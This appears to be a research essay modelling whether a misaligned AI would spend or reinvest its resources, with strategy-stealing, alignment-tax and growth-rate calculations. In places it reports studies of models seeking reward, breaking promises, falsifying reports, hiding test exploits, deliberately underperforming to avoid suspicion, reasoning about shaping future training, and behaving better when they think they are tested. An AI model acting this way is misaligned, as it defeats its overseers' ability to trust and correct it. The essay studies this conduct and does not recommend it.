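# Would a misaligned AI spend its resources or reinvest them?

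## What does it mean to assume that a misaligned AI only accumulates?

A misaligned AI pursues ends its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Most writing about such systems is about how to avoid building them. A smaller literature is about what happens if some exist anyway and have to compete with people whose own AIs serve them faithfully. They would compete for money, computers, energy and eventually the resources of space. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a numerical example. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up going to things humans like.

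Whether the hope is reasonable depends partly on what the AI does with its 1%. It can invest those resources to get more, or spend them on whatever it wants. Arguments about this kind of competition usually assume that the AI only invests.

### Copying the other side's strategy

Christiano's hope rests on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that the opponent could have used, even without seeing what the opponent does. For example, if an unaligned AI could get rich by trading shares, an aligned AI could trade in the same way and earn the profits for humans.

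The mathematics behind this comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which models the contest as a game in which the players' shares always add up to one. Each player picks an action, and the shares depend on those actions and possibly on a fact about the environment that no player knows. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares, so no player has an advantage because of their identity.

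If 99 of every 100 players form a coalition, they can split into 99 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and each group can independently follow the opponent's policy. All hundred groups are then doing the same thing, so by symmetry they have the same expected share. The opponent's expected share is 1% and the coalition's is 99%, whatever the unknown fact is. In general, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation.

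The result is narrower than it may look. The guaranteed share rises in steps (a half, two thirds, three quarters), and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition just short of two thirds of the players can get at most half of the shares. The majority also has to know the opponent's policy, and that policy has to work when someone else uses it. Taylor conceded that this last condition is a problem in the real world, where the best action depends on one's position. For example, a plan to mine the hill behind one's own factory is of little use to a rival on the coast.

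A further restriction, more important here, is that the players in Taylor's game want only shares. No move lets a player trade some of its share for something it likes better, so players can never choose to spend.

Christiano had his own reasons for focusing on shares. The physical possibilities for using the universe depend mostly on distant stars, which nobody can yet affect. Settling space sooner would bring in somewhat more resources, but human decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take far longer. So unless people cause extinction, their actions now mostly change how much weight different preferences carry in the outcome.

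### Why the influence has to be flexible

Flexible influence is power or resources whose owner can decide later what to use them for. Money, computer chips and power stations are flexible, but a finished monument is not. Humans need flexible influence because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, and an aligned AI that gathers general-purpose resources for them gives them time to work it out.

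An AI that wants paperclips (the standard example of a goal no human shares) has no such uncertainty. It could start making clips on its first day. For strategy-stealing to work, a good plan for filling the world with clips must translate into an equally good plan for gathering resources with no fixed purpose. This seems plausible during a period of growth, since making clips and building a human civilisation would both require steel, electricity and land.

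An AI's share of flexible influence also doesn't measure how well it is achieving its goals. If an AI wants to make paperclips, each finished paperclip is a success by its own standards, but the paperclip no longer gives it influence over anything. An AI that makes many paperclips early may be getting exactly what it wants while its share of flexible influence shrinks.

### The eleventh way to fail

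Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, but still judged it a good enough approximation to reason with. Some of his readers saw the same list as a reason to drop the assumption. The failure he considered most important is a failure to solve alignment, because people who can build smart AIs but not aligned ones have no AI that will copy the strategy for them. Another is that humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and humans may have no matching threat.

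The last item on the list, "Other preferences", is that people care about a lot besides their influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI spends all its resources on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. Christiano wrote that it would not be too surprising if the AI then ended up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

If the AI has 1 of 100 units of resources and puts in all of it, while humans put in 9.9 of their 99, the total effort is 10.9 units and the AI's share is about 9%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage that a majority might recover, for instance by taxing savers. The researcher Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

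This calculation depends on two spending decisions, but discussion has focused almost entirely on the humans'. Humans use nine tenths of their resources for other purposes, while the AI is simply assumed to use none. If the AI also kept back nine tenths for its own ends, it would put in 0.1 units against the humans' 9.9 and end with 1% of the influence, the same share it started with. If it kept back half, it would end with a little under 5%. If it put in only a twentieth, its share would fall to about half a percent. These figures cover a single round of spending, and the differences compound when both sides reinvest year after year.

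### Consumption and investment

Consumption means using resources for something valued in itself, so that they no longer produce further resources or influence. Investment means using resources to gain more resources or influence later. For example, an AI that values paperclips is investing when it builds factories and consuming when it makes paperclips, even though making them is also a kind of production.

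Suppose a misaligned AI owns a plant that produces 100 tonnes of steel a year. If it puts 80 tonnes into new furnaces and machines and 20 tonnes into paperclips, its saving rate, the share of income that it reinvests, is 80%. A pure accumulator keeps its saving rate at 100% for as long as it can still grow, so it may make no paperclips for a very long time, even if they are all it wants.

The word "consume" has a second use that can cause confusion. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the whole Earth to build supercomputers. The planet would be gone, but the machine would have more computing power than before, so at that stage it would be investing. In the same way, some writers say that an expanding agent "consumes" a star system when it burns the matter there to reach other systems sooner. That too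 is investment, because the agent gives up the matter for the sake of having more later. (For an agent that values expansion in itself, the two categories run together.)

Resources can also go to waste. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* distinguished the race to accumulate resources from what the winners finally do with them. The commenter worried that military conflict, costly signalling and risky races might use up so much that little would remain to consume at the end. Resources lost in this way produce no paperclips for anyone. Several parties invest them to gain a larger share of the total, and their investments cancel each other out.

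### Where the assumption comes from, and where it is still in use

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, which Christiano wrote five years before he wrote about strategy-stealing, describes a simple model that shows why saving looks so important. Today's resources produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls them today controls what they produce. If everyone invested everything, the world would grow but the distribution of resources would never change, so someone who gained 1% of the world's resources would keep that share for a very long time. If some invest less than others, their share gradually falls until those with extremely patient values control the great majority of resources.

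Christiano called this model naive and empirically untenable. Real economies do not have saving rates close to 100%, and fortunes from a thousand years ago have had little predictable effect on the present. His explanation was that people are the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation, however much of the world they own now. Machines are different, because whoever makes a machine can own both it and its output. Once machines do most of the work, the world may resemble the naive model much more closely.

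If that is right, AI raises the reward for saving, but that doesn't mean any particular AI wants the reward. Agents in the model differ in how patient they are, and a misaligned AI gains an advantage only if it is one of the patient ones.

Recent work still makes similar assumptions, sometimes explicitly. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humans and an AI bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The human payoff levels off as the human share grows, while the AI's output of whatever it values keeps rising in proportion to its share. Once humans can neither withhold something the AI needs nor seriously harm it, they stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares about them. As the AI's capability grows, the care required approaches perfect alignment. Mohseni states that this last result depends on a "premise of insatiable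 goals".

An AI with insatiable goals doesn't necessarily save much. It could want unlimited paperclips and still turn all its steel into paperclips today. Accumulation enters Mohseni's argument later, where AI variants compete and those that keep more resources spread faster. That assumption is reasonable if the variants use what they keep to spread, but a variant that kept more and consumed all of it would have nothing extra to spread with.

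By contrast, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model, built at the Bank for International Settlements, in which a firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem the test was for. It cares about both the firm's profit and its own score, and each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before. It diverts capacity until the expected profit lost from one more unit would matter as much to it as the score gained.

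This misaligned AI consumes its resources. The capacity it diverts gets it a score it values, but no further capacity. When Pinter extends the model over many periods, human households save and build up the stock of AI. But the AI cannot invest on its own account, so the model leaves open whether it would still pursue scores now if it could instead build more computers and get far higher scores later.

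### The alignment tax, and what might offset it

Besides spending, alignment itself may be a handicap in this contest. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page defines the tax as what developers give up, such as time, computing power or performance, to ensure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. If there were no tax, there would be no reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the opposite extreme, aligning a system would make it useless. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

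People who train language models often measure something narrower. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The tax can be small by this kind of measure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, reports that adding synthetic data to a model's initial training has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. This is encouraging, but test scores don't measure how fast an AI accumulates resources. An aligned AI might match its rival on every test and still accumulate more slowly because it waits for human approval or refuses to cheat its trading partners.

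In a contest over resources, it is convenient to express the tax as a lower return. If a misaligned AI earns 10% a year on what it invests and an aligned AI earns 9%, the tax is one percentage point, or a tenth of the return. Extra developer time is harder to express this way, because a six-month delay sets the aligned side back once and need not slow its growth afterwards.

In Christiano's example, the humans' other preferences put the aligned side at a disadvantage, and any alignment tax would add to it. The misaligned AI has no comparable disadvantage because it is assumed to spend nothing. But with the returns just given, a misaligned AI that spends a tenth of its income and reinvests the rest grows at 9% a year, as fast as an aligned AI that pays the tax and reinvests everything. If the misaligned AI spends less than a tenth, it offsets only part of the tax, and if the aligned side spends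 too, the misaligned AI grows faster again. The hope to be tested is that a misaligned AI would want to spend enough, and early enough, to offset some or all of the alignment tax.

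## Which values would make a misaligned AI spend, and do current models show signs of them?

Suppose again that a misaligned AI owns a steel plant and likes paperclips. Whether it makes clips this year or builds more furnaces also depends on how it values clips at different dates, how many it wants, and whether it plans at all. At least five kinds of values could keep it from reinvesting everything: impatience, satiable values, a need for a steady flow of something, urges triggered by particular situations, and scruples or tastes about how to gain resources. One AI could have several of these.

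### Impatience and satiable values

An impatient AI has a high discount rate. Suppose a tonne of steel that goes into furnaces today yields 1.1 tonnes next year, a return of 10%. With a discount rate of 20%, the AI values next year's 1.1 tonnes of clips as much as 0.92 tonnes today, so it makes a tonne of clips now. With a discount rate of 5%, it values them as much as 1.05 tonnes today, so it builds furnaces. The same is true next year, so the AI keeps building for as long as the plant can grow.

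Suppose an AI that values paperclips can earn a 10% return by reinvesting. If every clip is worth as much to it as the last, it either reinvests everything or spends everything, and it still reinvests everything at a discount rate of 9%. If extra clips are worth less the more it makes in a year, it may do some of both. Economists often assume that each doubling of a year's consumption adds the same amount of value (a logarithmic utility function). A far-sighted planner with such values consumes each year a share of its wealth roughly equal to its discount rate. At a discount rate of 3%, the AI consumes 3% of its wealth, or 30% of its income, and saves the other 70%. At 10% it consumes its whole income and stops growing. At higher rates it also consumes its capital, for example by melting down its furnaces to make clips.

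An AI with satiable values might want a million paperclips and get almost nothing from any more. A paperclip weighs about a gram, so a million take one tonne of steel, or 1% of the yearly output of a 100-tonne plant. Such values therefore imply very little spending, but they matter because they leave the AI with no further use for the plant. It might let the plant stand idle, sell it, or keep expanding it out of habit.

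The AI might also want its million clips to exist forever, with as much certainty as it can get. It could then devote the whole plant to vaults and guards, and to more furnaces to supply them. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% adds less than 1% to what the AI expects to achieve, but if it wants nothing else, it would use any amount of steel for even that small gain. So satiable values only stop an AI from accumulating if it also settles for reasonable certainty, or doesn't care much about the far future.

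### Steady flows, urges and scruples

Some values take continuous upkeep to satisfy. An AI that wants a particular simulation to keep running has to supply it with computers and power every year. Suppose this uses the equivalent of 20 of the 100 tonnes of steel the AI's plant produces each year, so the AI can save at most 80% of its income. Once the plant has doubled, the same upkeep leaves 90% to save, and after another doubling, 95%. Fixed upkeep therefore limits saving mainly while the AI is small, unless the AI wants the process to grow along with its resources.

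Running out is also especially bad for an AI that needs a continuing flow of resources. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) model an agent whose budget rises or falls with each gain or loss, and which has to stop for good if the budget reaches zero. When enough is at stake in later rounds, the agent may choose a safer action over the one with the best average result.

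Close to the end, it may do the reverse and gamble. In their example, an AI assistant has 10 points of a user's goodwill left and one round to go. A moderate answer is worth 7 points on average, and an extreme answer is worth 4.5 because it carries a 5% risk of losing 100 points. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so to the assistant the extreme answer is worth 9 and the moderate one 8, and it chooses the extreme answer. The budget in this model keeps the agent itself going, but an AI with a process to protect faces much the same problem. While it expects a long future, it has a reason to hold reserves, which don't grow while they sit idle.

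An AI might also have no overall plan for its resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the worry that training produces a "complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives/heuristics" that happened to earn high reward. He finds it plausible that AI motives will stay alien in this way, though he is less sure than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, that disaster follows. Such an AI might stop to speed up every slow program it comes across. How much it spends would then depend on its surroundings. Among thousands of slow programs, its saving rate could be close to zero, but where there was little to trigger its drives, it might accumulate resources simply because it had no urge to spend them.

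An AI might have scruples or tastes about how it gains resources. For example, it might refuse to threaten anybody. Refusing uses up no resources, so strictly it isn't consumption, but it lowers the AI's return, just as an alignment tax would. An AI that dislikes ugly machinery might pay double for elegant furnaces, which are partly an investment and partly a luxury.

Carlsmith wants much of AI systems' safety to depend on motives of this kind, which apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes. A misaligned AI could end up with some of them even if its developers failed at the rest. He also mentions a standard concern that an AI with some long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy that doesn't violate its scruples.

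### Messy values and simple ones

Having many different goals would not by itself make an AI spend. An AI with a hundred unrelated goals, all about the distant future, would save for each of them just as the paperclip AI does.

An AI could also have an urge to acquire resources. One explanation Carlsmith gives for power-seeking in existing models is that a drive for power or survival, at first useful as a means to other goals, has become an end in itself. An AI that took spare computing power whenever it saw some would accumulate resources even without a plan.

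Conversely, a goal as simple as "make as many paperclips as possible by Friday" would lead an AI to spend its resources. It might build furnaces until Wednesday, but by Friday it would have turned everything it could into paperclips.

How much an AI will save is harder to predict when it has a mix of patient and impatient values, because it depends on how the AI divides its property among them. Suppose an AI has several impatient drives and one patient, insatiable goal, and sets aside a fixed share of its property for each. It spends the impatient drives' shares while the patient goal's share grows, so eventually most of what it owns serves the patient goal. If the property is instead a common pool, the AI may spend it all on the impatient drives before it can grow.

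### Money now or money later

The most direct evidence on impatience comes from experiments in which language models choose between sums of money at different dates. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models either $1,000 immediately or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They used the choices to estimate the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, for each delay. If that sum is $2,000 at two years, the model values a dollar in two years half as much as a dollar now.

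They then compared exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage every month, with hyperbolic discounting, in which it falls steeply at first and then flattens out, as it tends to in people. The hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the exponential curve matched them poorly. The hyperbolic curve also fit the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The main analysis left out any model whose answers gave no consistent curve.

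Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models put considerable weight on the future. This seems too strong, because the shape of a model's discount curve reveals little about how steep it is. On a hyperbolic curve, the present value of a sum is the sum divided by (1 + k × delay), so the curve can be steep or shallow depending on k.

The shape of the discount curve also matters because it can make preferences reverse as payments get closer. With k at 0.2 per month, $110 next month is worth $92 now, so $100 today is better. If both payments are a year further off, the $110 is better, because $110 after 13 months is worth about $31 now and $100 after 12 months is worth about $29. An AI that valued paperclips in this way would plan to start saving next year but, when next year came, would make paperclips instead.

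Studies disagree about how steeply models discount the future. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model tested discounted more steeply than people do, over delays from one month to fifty years. More recent results suggest the opposite. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues used a standard 27-question test and found discount rates (k) below 0.005 per day, against about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth at least $67 today to a model and about $43 to a person. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compares seven models with the populations of 53 countries and finds that the models cluster at the patient end of the ranking.

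Some of this patience is odd, though. *Artificial Finance* measures time preference with two numbers: β, which multiplies the value of anything that isn't immediate, and δ, which multiplies it again for each period of waiting. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and two other models, δ was above 1, which means they valued a sum more the longer they had to wait for it. Gemini's median β was 1.13, a bias towards the future that people rarely show. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), several models steered towards sadness did not reliably choose to wait more often when the reward for waiting rose relative to the delay.

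Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models considered when the money was needed. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, and included a deadline in some prompts. When the money was needed within one to five years, only the six-month option would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models compared, only frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 95% to 100% of these prompts correctly. Weaker models' apparent patience may therefore partly reflect a failure to relate the payment dates to when the money is needed.

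A model's answers are also easy to change. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented. Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4 by adding a vector to Qwen3-4B's internal activations.

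### A marshmallow test

One experiment comes closer to testing consumption. In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, children could eat a treat now or wait for a bigger one. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts this choice for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Each simulated minute, an agent had to say whether it waited or ate the marshmallow. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting the full 20 minutes earned 2.

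Across 19,200 runs, 76% of the agents waited to the end. About 12.5% ate at the very first step, half of all those who ate. The character that the researchers assigned strongly affected the result. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult, and about 30 times higher for an agent that craved sweets than for one that was neutral about them. When the researchers removed both age and craving from the prompts, almost every agent waited.

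Smaller cues also had an effect. Agents that could not see what others were doing had 22% lower odds of eating than those that could. Making an agent question itself before each decision raised its odds of eating by 42%, though the researchers had expected this kind of scaffolding to help.

Manakina and colleagues wrote the craving into the prompt, so although the result looks like an urge that depends on context, it mainly shows that the model can play an impatient character convincingly. Without a character to play, the model waited almost every time. That is better evidence of its default behaviour, though the model may have recognised a famous experiment with a well-known right answer.

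### Satiation and scruples

There is less evidence on the other kinds of values, some of it again from Mazeika and colleagues. They had models choose between different quantities of goods, such as lives in various countries, and found that logarithmic curves often fitted the choices very well. On such a curve, going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds as much value as going from a million to two million. Each extra unit counts for less, but the total never levels off, so this is evidence of diminishing returns, not satiation.

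They also scored possible outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' preferences. More capable models tended to be more averse to coercive power, although some capable models were exceptions. Preferences for non-coercive power were moderately positive and did not change with scale. An AI that kept these preferences would be reluctant to use force but still willing to accumulate wealth.

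### What hypothetical choices leave out

Choices between money now and money later are an awkward test for impatience, because savers also want money early so they can invest it. Suppose an AI can earn 10% a year, and someone offers it $1,000 now or $1,050 in a year. An AI that only wants to accumulate money would take the $1,000, since it could invest it and have $1,100 by then, but an observer could easily mistake this choice for impatience.

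An AI that wants to spend everything today could also be mistaken for a patient one. If it can borrow at 5%, it should prefer $1,100 in a year to $1,000 now, because it can borrow almost $1,048 against the later payment and spend that immediately. In both cases, a sensible choice depends on interest rates and is little evidence of what the AI would do with the money.

A model also can't spend the dollars in a prompt, so its answer may reflect the financial advice in its training data, the character it is playing, or the layout of the question. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different risks and returns. Every model was averse to risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly consistent. But the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers reordered the options or added a third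 that was plainly worse. The researchers could also fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) to bring its attitude to risk close to any target they set.

Such choices are still evidence of a model's defaults. If a user gives an agent a budget and vague instructions, its default attitude to risk or delay will affect how it uses the money. An autonomous system might treat its own resources the same way. It is unclear how far these defaults would carry over, since they carry over only partly even from one kind of question to another. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely instead of choosing from a pair, the largest models named the outcome they had rated highest somewhat more than 60% of the time.

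Buchanan and Foster also limited each answer to a single token (a word or part of a word), which they compare to fast, intuitive thinking. But an AI in charge of a steel plant would have time to think. A more realistic test would give an agent a budget that carried over between tasks and let it buy either more computing power or something it had shown signs of wanting for itself. The share it spent on computing power would roughly measure its saving rate.

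### Reward-seeking as a test case

Current models show signs of seeking reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often a program) scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model may learn to pursue a high score instead of the task its developers intended.

How much a reward-seeking AI would accumulate depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants a high score on the present task, it takes few resources to satisfy, because the score has a maximum, the task ends soon, and a right answer or a successful cheat gets the AI everything it wants. The AI in Pinter's economic model, which diverts computing power to its own score, is roughly of this type.

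If the AI instead wants its score to stay at the maximum forever, it has to protect the grader, the computer it runs on and the power supply from anyone who might switch them off. No amount of resources can guarantee that protection, so this AI has a reason to accumulate them for as long as it can. An AI that wants the largest possible total score over all future time has the same reason. The three AIs would be very hard to tell apart during an ordinary training task.

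In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) drew a related distinction between terminal reward-seekers, which value the grader's approval in itself, and instrumental ones, which seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. An instrumental reward-seeker is investing, since it uses each good score to secure something else.

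Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tried to measure how far models follow the grader when it conflicts with users or developers. To change what a model believed, they trained it on thousands of generated documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that described an invented state of affairs. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. Another learned the reverse. If each copy then leans towards what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

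They applied the method to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. They started with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws. The models' leanings changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

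The researchers then tested the model's honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then needs the tool to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions was also much larger for the late version in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

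Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two of these. On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, and the cheating version shifted 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

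To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built models to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right one, though it sometimes failed for the model built to please users. The o3 results come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Still, the change between early and late versions is large. The researchers examined several other explanations, such as better recall of the documents, and none accounted for it.

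The method's main limitation for the question of spending is that it can't distinguish a model that seeks a score now from one that seeks scores or influence later. Højmark and colleagues state that terminal and instrumental reward-seeking look the same while oversight is present. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, since a model might think about graders in coding tasks and hardly at all in conversation. Reward-seeking in such a model is closer to an urge than a lasting goal. If the model ran a steel plant with no grader, it might not seek reward at all, and these experiments don't show what it would do instead.

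### Signs of looking ahead

Højmark and colleagues cite two observations suggesting that models sometimes look beyond the immediate score. Anthropic documented a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these exploits revealed information about a task's secret tests.

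The first case is ambiguous, because a model whose only goal was a good score on this one task would also have a reason to avoid suspicion if it could lose that score by being discovered. The second case is investment on a very small scale, since the model used early submissions to do better in a later one.

Concern about later training is stronger evidence, because it is about what happens after the task ends. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. They noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research. In some cases the model reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely later, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody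 had prompted it to, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

An AI that cared only about its present score would have no motive to reason this way. Accepting a lower score today so that its successors share its values is an investment in influence, even if the AI owns nothing. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers intended the goals it was protecting, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect misaligned goals in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If they are right, an easily satisfied kind of reward-seeking could develop into a more patient one as training continues. But this is a guess about one model's history, and the model reasoned this way only occasionally.

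Models' awareness of tests makes this evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI researchers found that by the end of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its situation could be so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. At least some models behave differently when they believe they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same change had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

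These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on one environment, but a test of spending could have the same problem. A model that expects observers to see saving as a sign of power-seeking has a reason to spend freely during the test, regardless of what it would do with an unmonitored budget.

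## How much would spending slow a misaligned AI's growth?

How much spending would hold back a misaligned AI depends on how the spending changes as the AI grows. If it spends a fifth of its income every year, it falls steadily further behind an AI that spends nothing. If it spends a fifth of its property only once, it stays a fifth smaller than that other AI, however long both keep growing.

### The growth equation

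Let K be the resources an AI owns, r the yearly return on them, and C what it consumes in a year. Its resources then change at the rate

dK/dt = rK − C

which is income minus consumption. If the AI's steel plant is worth 1,000 tonnes of steel and the return is 10%, its income is 100 tonnes a year. If it makes 20 tonnes of paperclips, the plant grows by 80 tonnes' worth.

If C is zero, the solution is K(t) = K0 × e^(rt), where K0 is what the AI starts with. At a return of 10%, the plant doubles about every seven years. It is convenient to measure growth in doublings, because ten doublings multiply a pure accumulator's resources by 1,024 whether each takes seven years or seven weeks. If the return changes along the way, some doublings only take longer than others.

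Income here means what is left after replacing worn-out machines. *Emergent inequality and endogenous dynamics in a simple behavioral macroeconomic model* (Asano, Kolb and colleagues, 2019) counts income before replacements, so a household's capital grows by its saving rate times that income, minus depreciation. The gap between the two measures can be large. Suppose machines return 40% of their value a year before wear, and 30% of them wear out each year. An AI that spends a fifth of its gross output has 32% left to invest and needs 30% for replacements, so it grows at 2% a year instead of the 10% it would reach by spending nothing.

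### Four ways of spending

Suppose the AI earns a return of r on its resources and always reinvests the same share s of that income. Its resources then grow at a rate of s times r. If the return is 10% a year and the AI reinvests 80% of its income, its resources grow at 8% a year instead of 10%. By the time an AI that reinvests everything has doubled its resources ten times, this one has doubled its own about eight times. It has 256 times what it started with, a quarter of what the other AI has. After the same length of time again, it has only a sixteenth as much as the other AI, because the gap compounds.

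An AI might instead spend part of its property once, say on a monument, and reinvest everything afterwards. If it spends a fifth, it has 0.8 × K0 × e^(rt) from then on. Its property grows at the full rate and stays a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been.

An AI with a simulation to keep running has to spend a fixed amount F every year. The solution is then

K(t) = (K0 − F/r) × e^(rt) + F/r

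The AI grows almost as if it had given up F/r at the start. If the simulation takes 20 tonnes of steel a year (F) and the return is 10% a year (r), F/r is 200 tonnes, a fifth of the plant. That fifth supplies the simulation's steel forever, and the rest can grow at the full 10% a year.

Fixed upkeep is harmless only while it is well below income. With upkeep of 99 tonnes a year, the AI grows as if it had started with a hundredth of its plant. With 100 tonnes, it stays the same size forever. With 110 tonnes, it has to melt down furnaces to cover the shortfall, and the plant is gone in about three and a half doublings, or 24 years. Upkeep that grows causes a larger loss. If it grows at a rate q below r, the one-time loss is F/(r − q), so upkeep that starts at 20 tonnes a year and grows half as fast as the return is equivalent to losing 400 tonnes of plant at the start, instead of 200 for fixed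 upkeep.

Finally, an AI might grow until it has enough and then stop. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants only a high score from a grader, which might have no reason to grow at all. A more ambitious AI might stop after three doublings, at eight times its original size. A rival that started at the same size and kept growing would be 128 times as large as that AI after ten doublings.

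The table shows what each AI owns as a percentage of what a pure accumulator with the same start would own.

| Spending | 1 doubling | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of income, every year | 87% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| A fifth of property, once | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A fixed flow, at first a fifth of income | 90% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| Nothing until eight times its original size, then all income | 100% | 25% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |

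In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano called an AI's greater concern for the distant future only a one-time advantage. These patterns show when he was right. Suppose humans own 99% of resources and devote a tenth of them to the long run, while an AI owns 1% and devotes all of it. He is right if humans set that tenth aside once and never spend from it, because the ratio of long-run funds then stays at 9.9 to 1 and humans keep about 91% of the influence. But suppose humans own everything in common and reinvest a tenth of their income each year. By the time the AI's single unit has doubled ten times to 1,024, the humans' 99 units have doubled only once to 198, leaving humans with 16% of the total.

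### What it takes to offset the alignment tax

Now add an alignment tax t, which lowers the aligned side's return from r to r(1 − t). Let sA be the aligned side's saving rate and sU the misaligned AI's. If both reinvest a constant share of income, the aligned side grows at sA(1 − t)r and the AI at sU × r. After N doublings, the ratio of aligned to misaligned resources has changed by a factor of

2^((sA(1 − t) − sU) × N)

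The two sides break even when sU = sA(1 − t), where sU is the AI's savings rate, sA is the aligned side's savings rate, and t is the tax rate the aligned side pays. If the aligned side saves half its income and pays a 10% tax, it keeps up only if the AI saves 45% or less.

Suppose the aligned side saves 80% and pays a 10% tax, while the AI saves 50%. The exponent is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22 per doubling, so the ratio of the aligned side's resources to the AI's grows by a factor of about 4.6 in ten doublings. An even split becomes 82 to 18 in the aligned side's favor. The aligned side gains share only because the AI grows more slowly, since the resources the AI spends don't go to the aligned side.

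The aligned side's share shrinks if it saves less than the AI. If the aligned side saves 50%, the AI saves 90% and the tax is 10%, the exponent is −0.45. An aligned share of 99% then falls to about 81% in ten doublings and below half in 15. Most of the decline comes from the difference in saving. Without any tax, the aligned share would still fall to about 86% in ten doublings.

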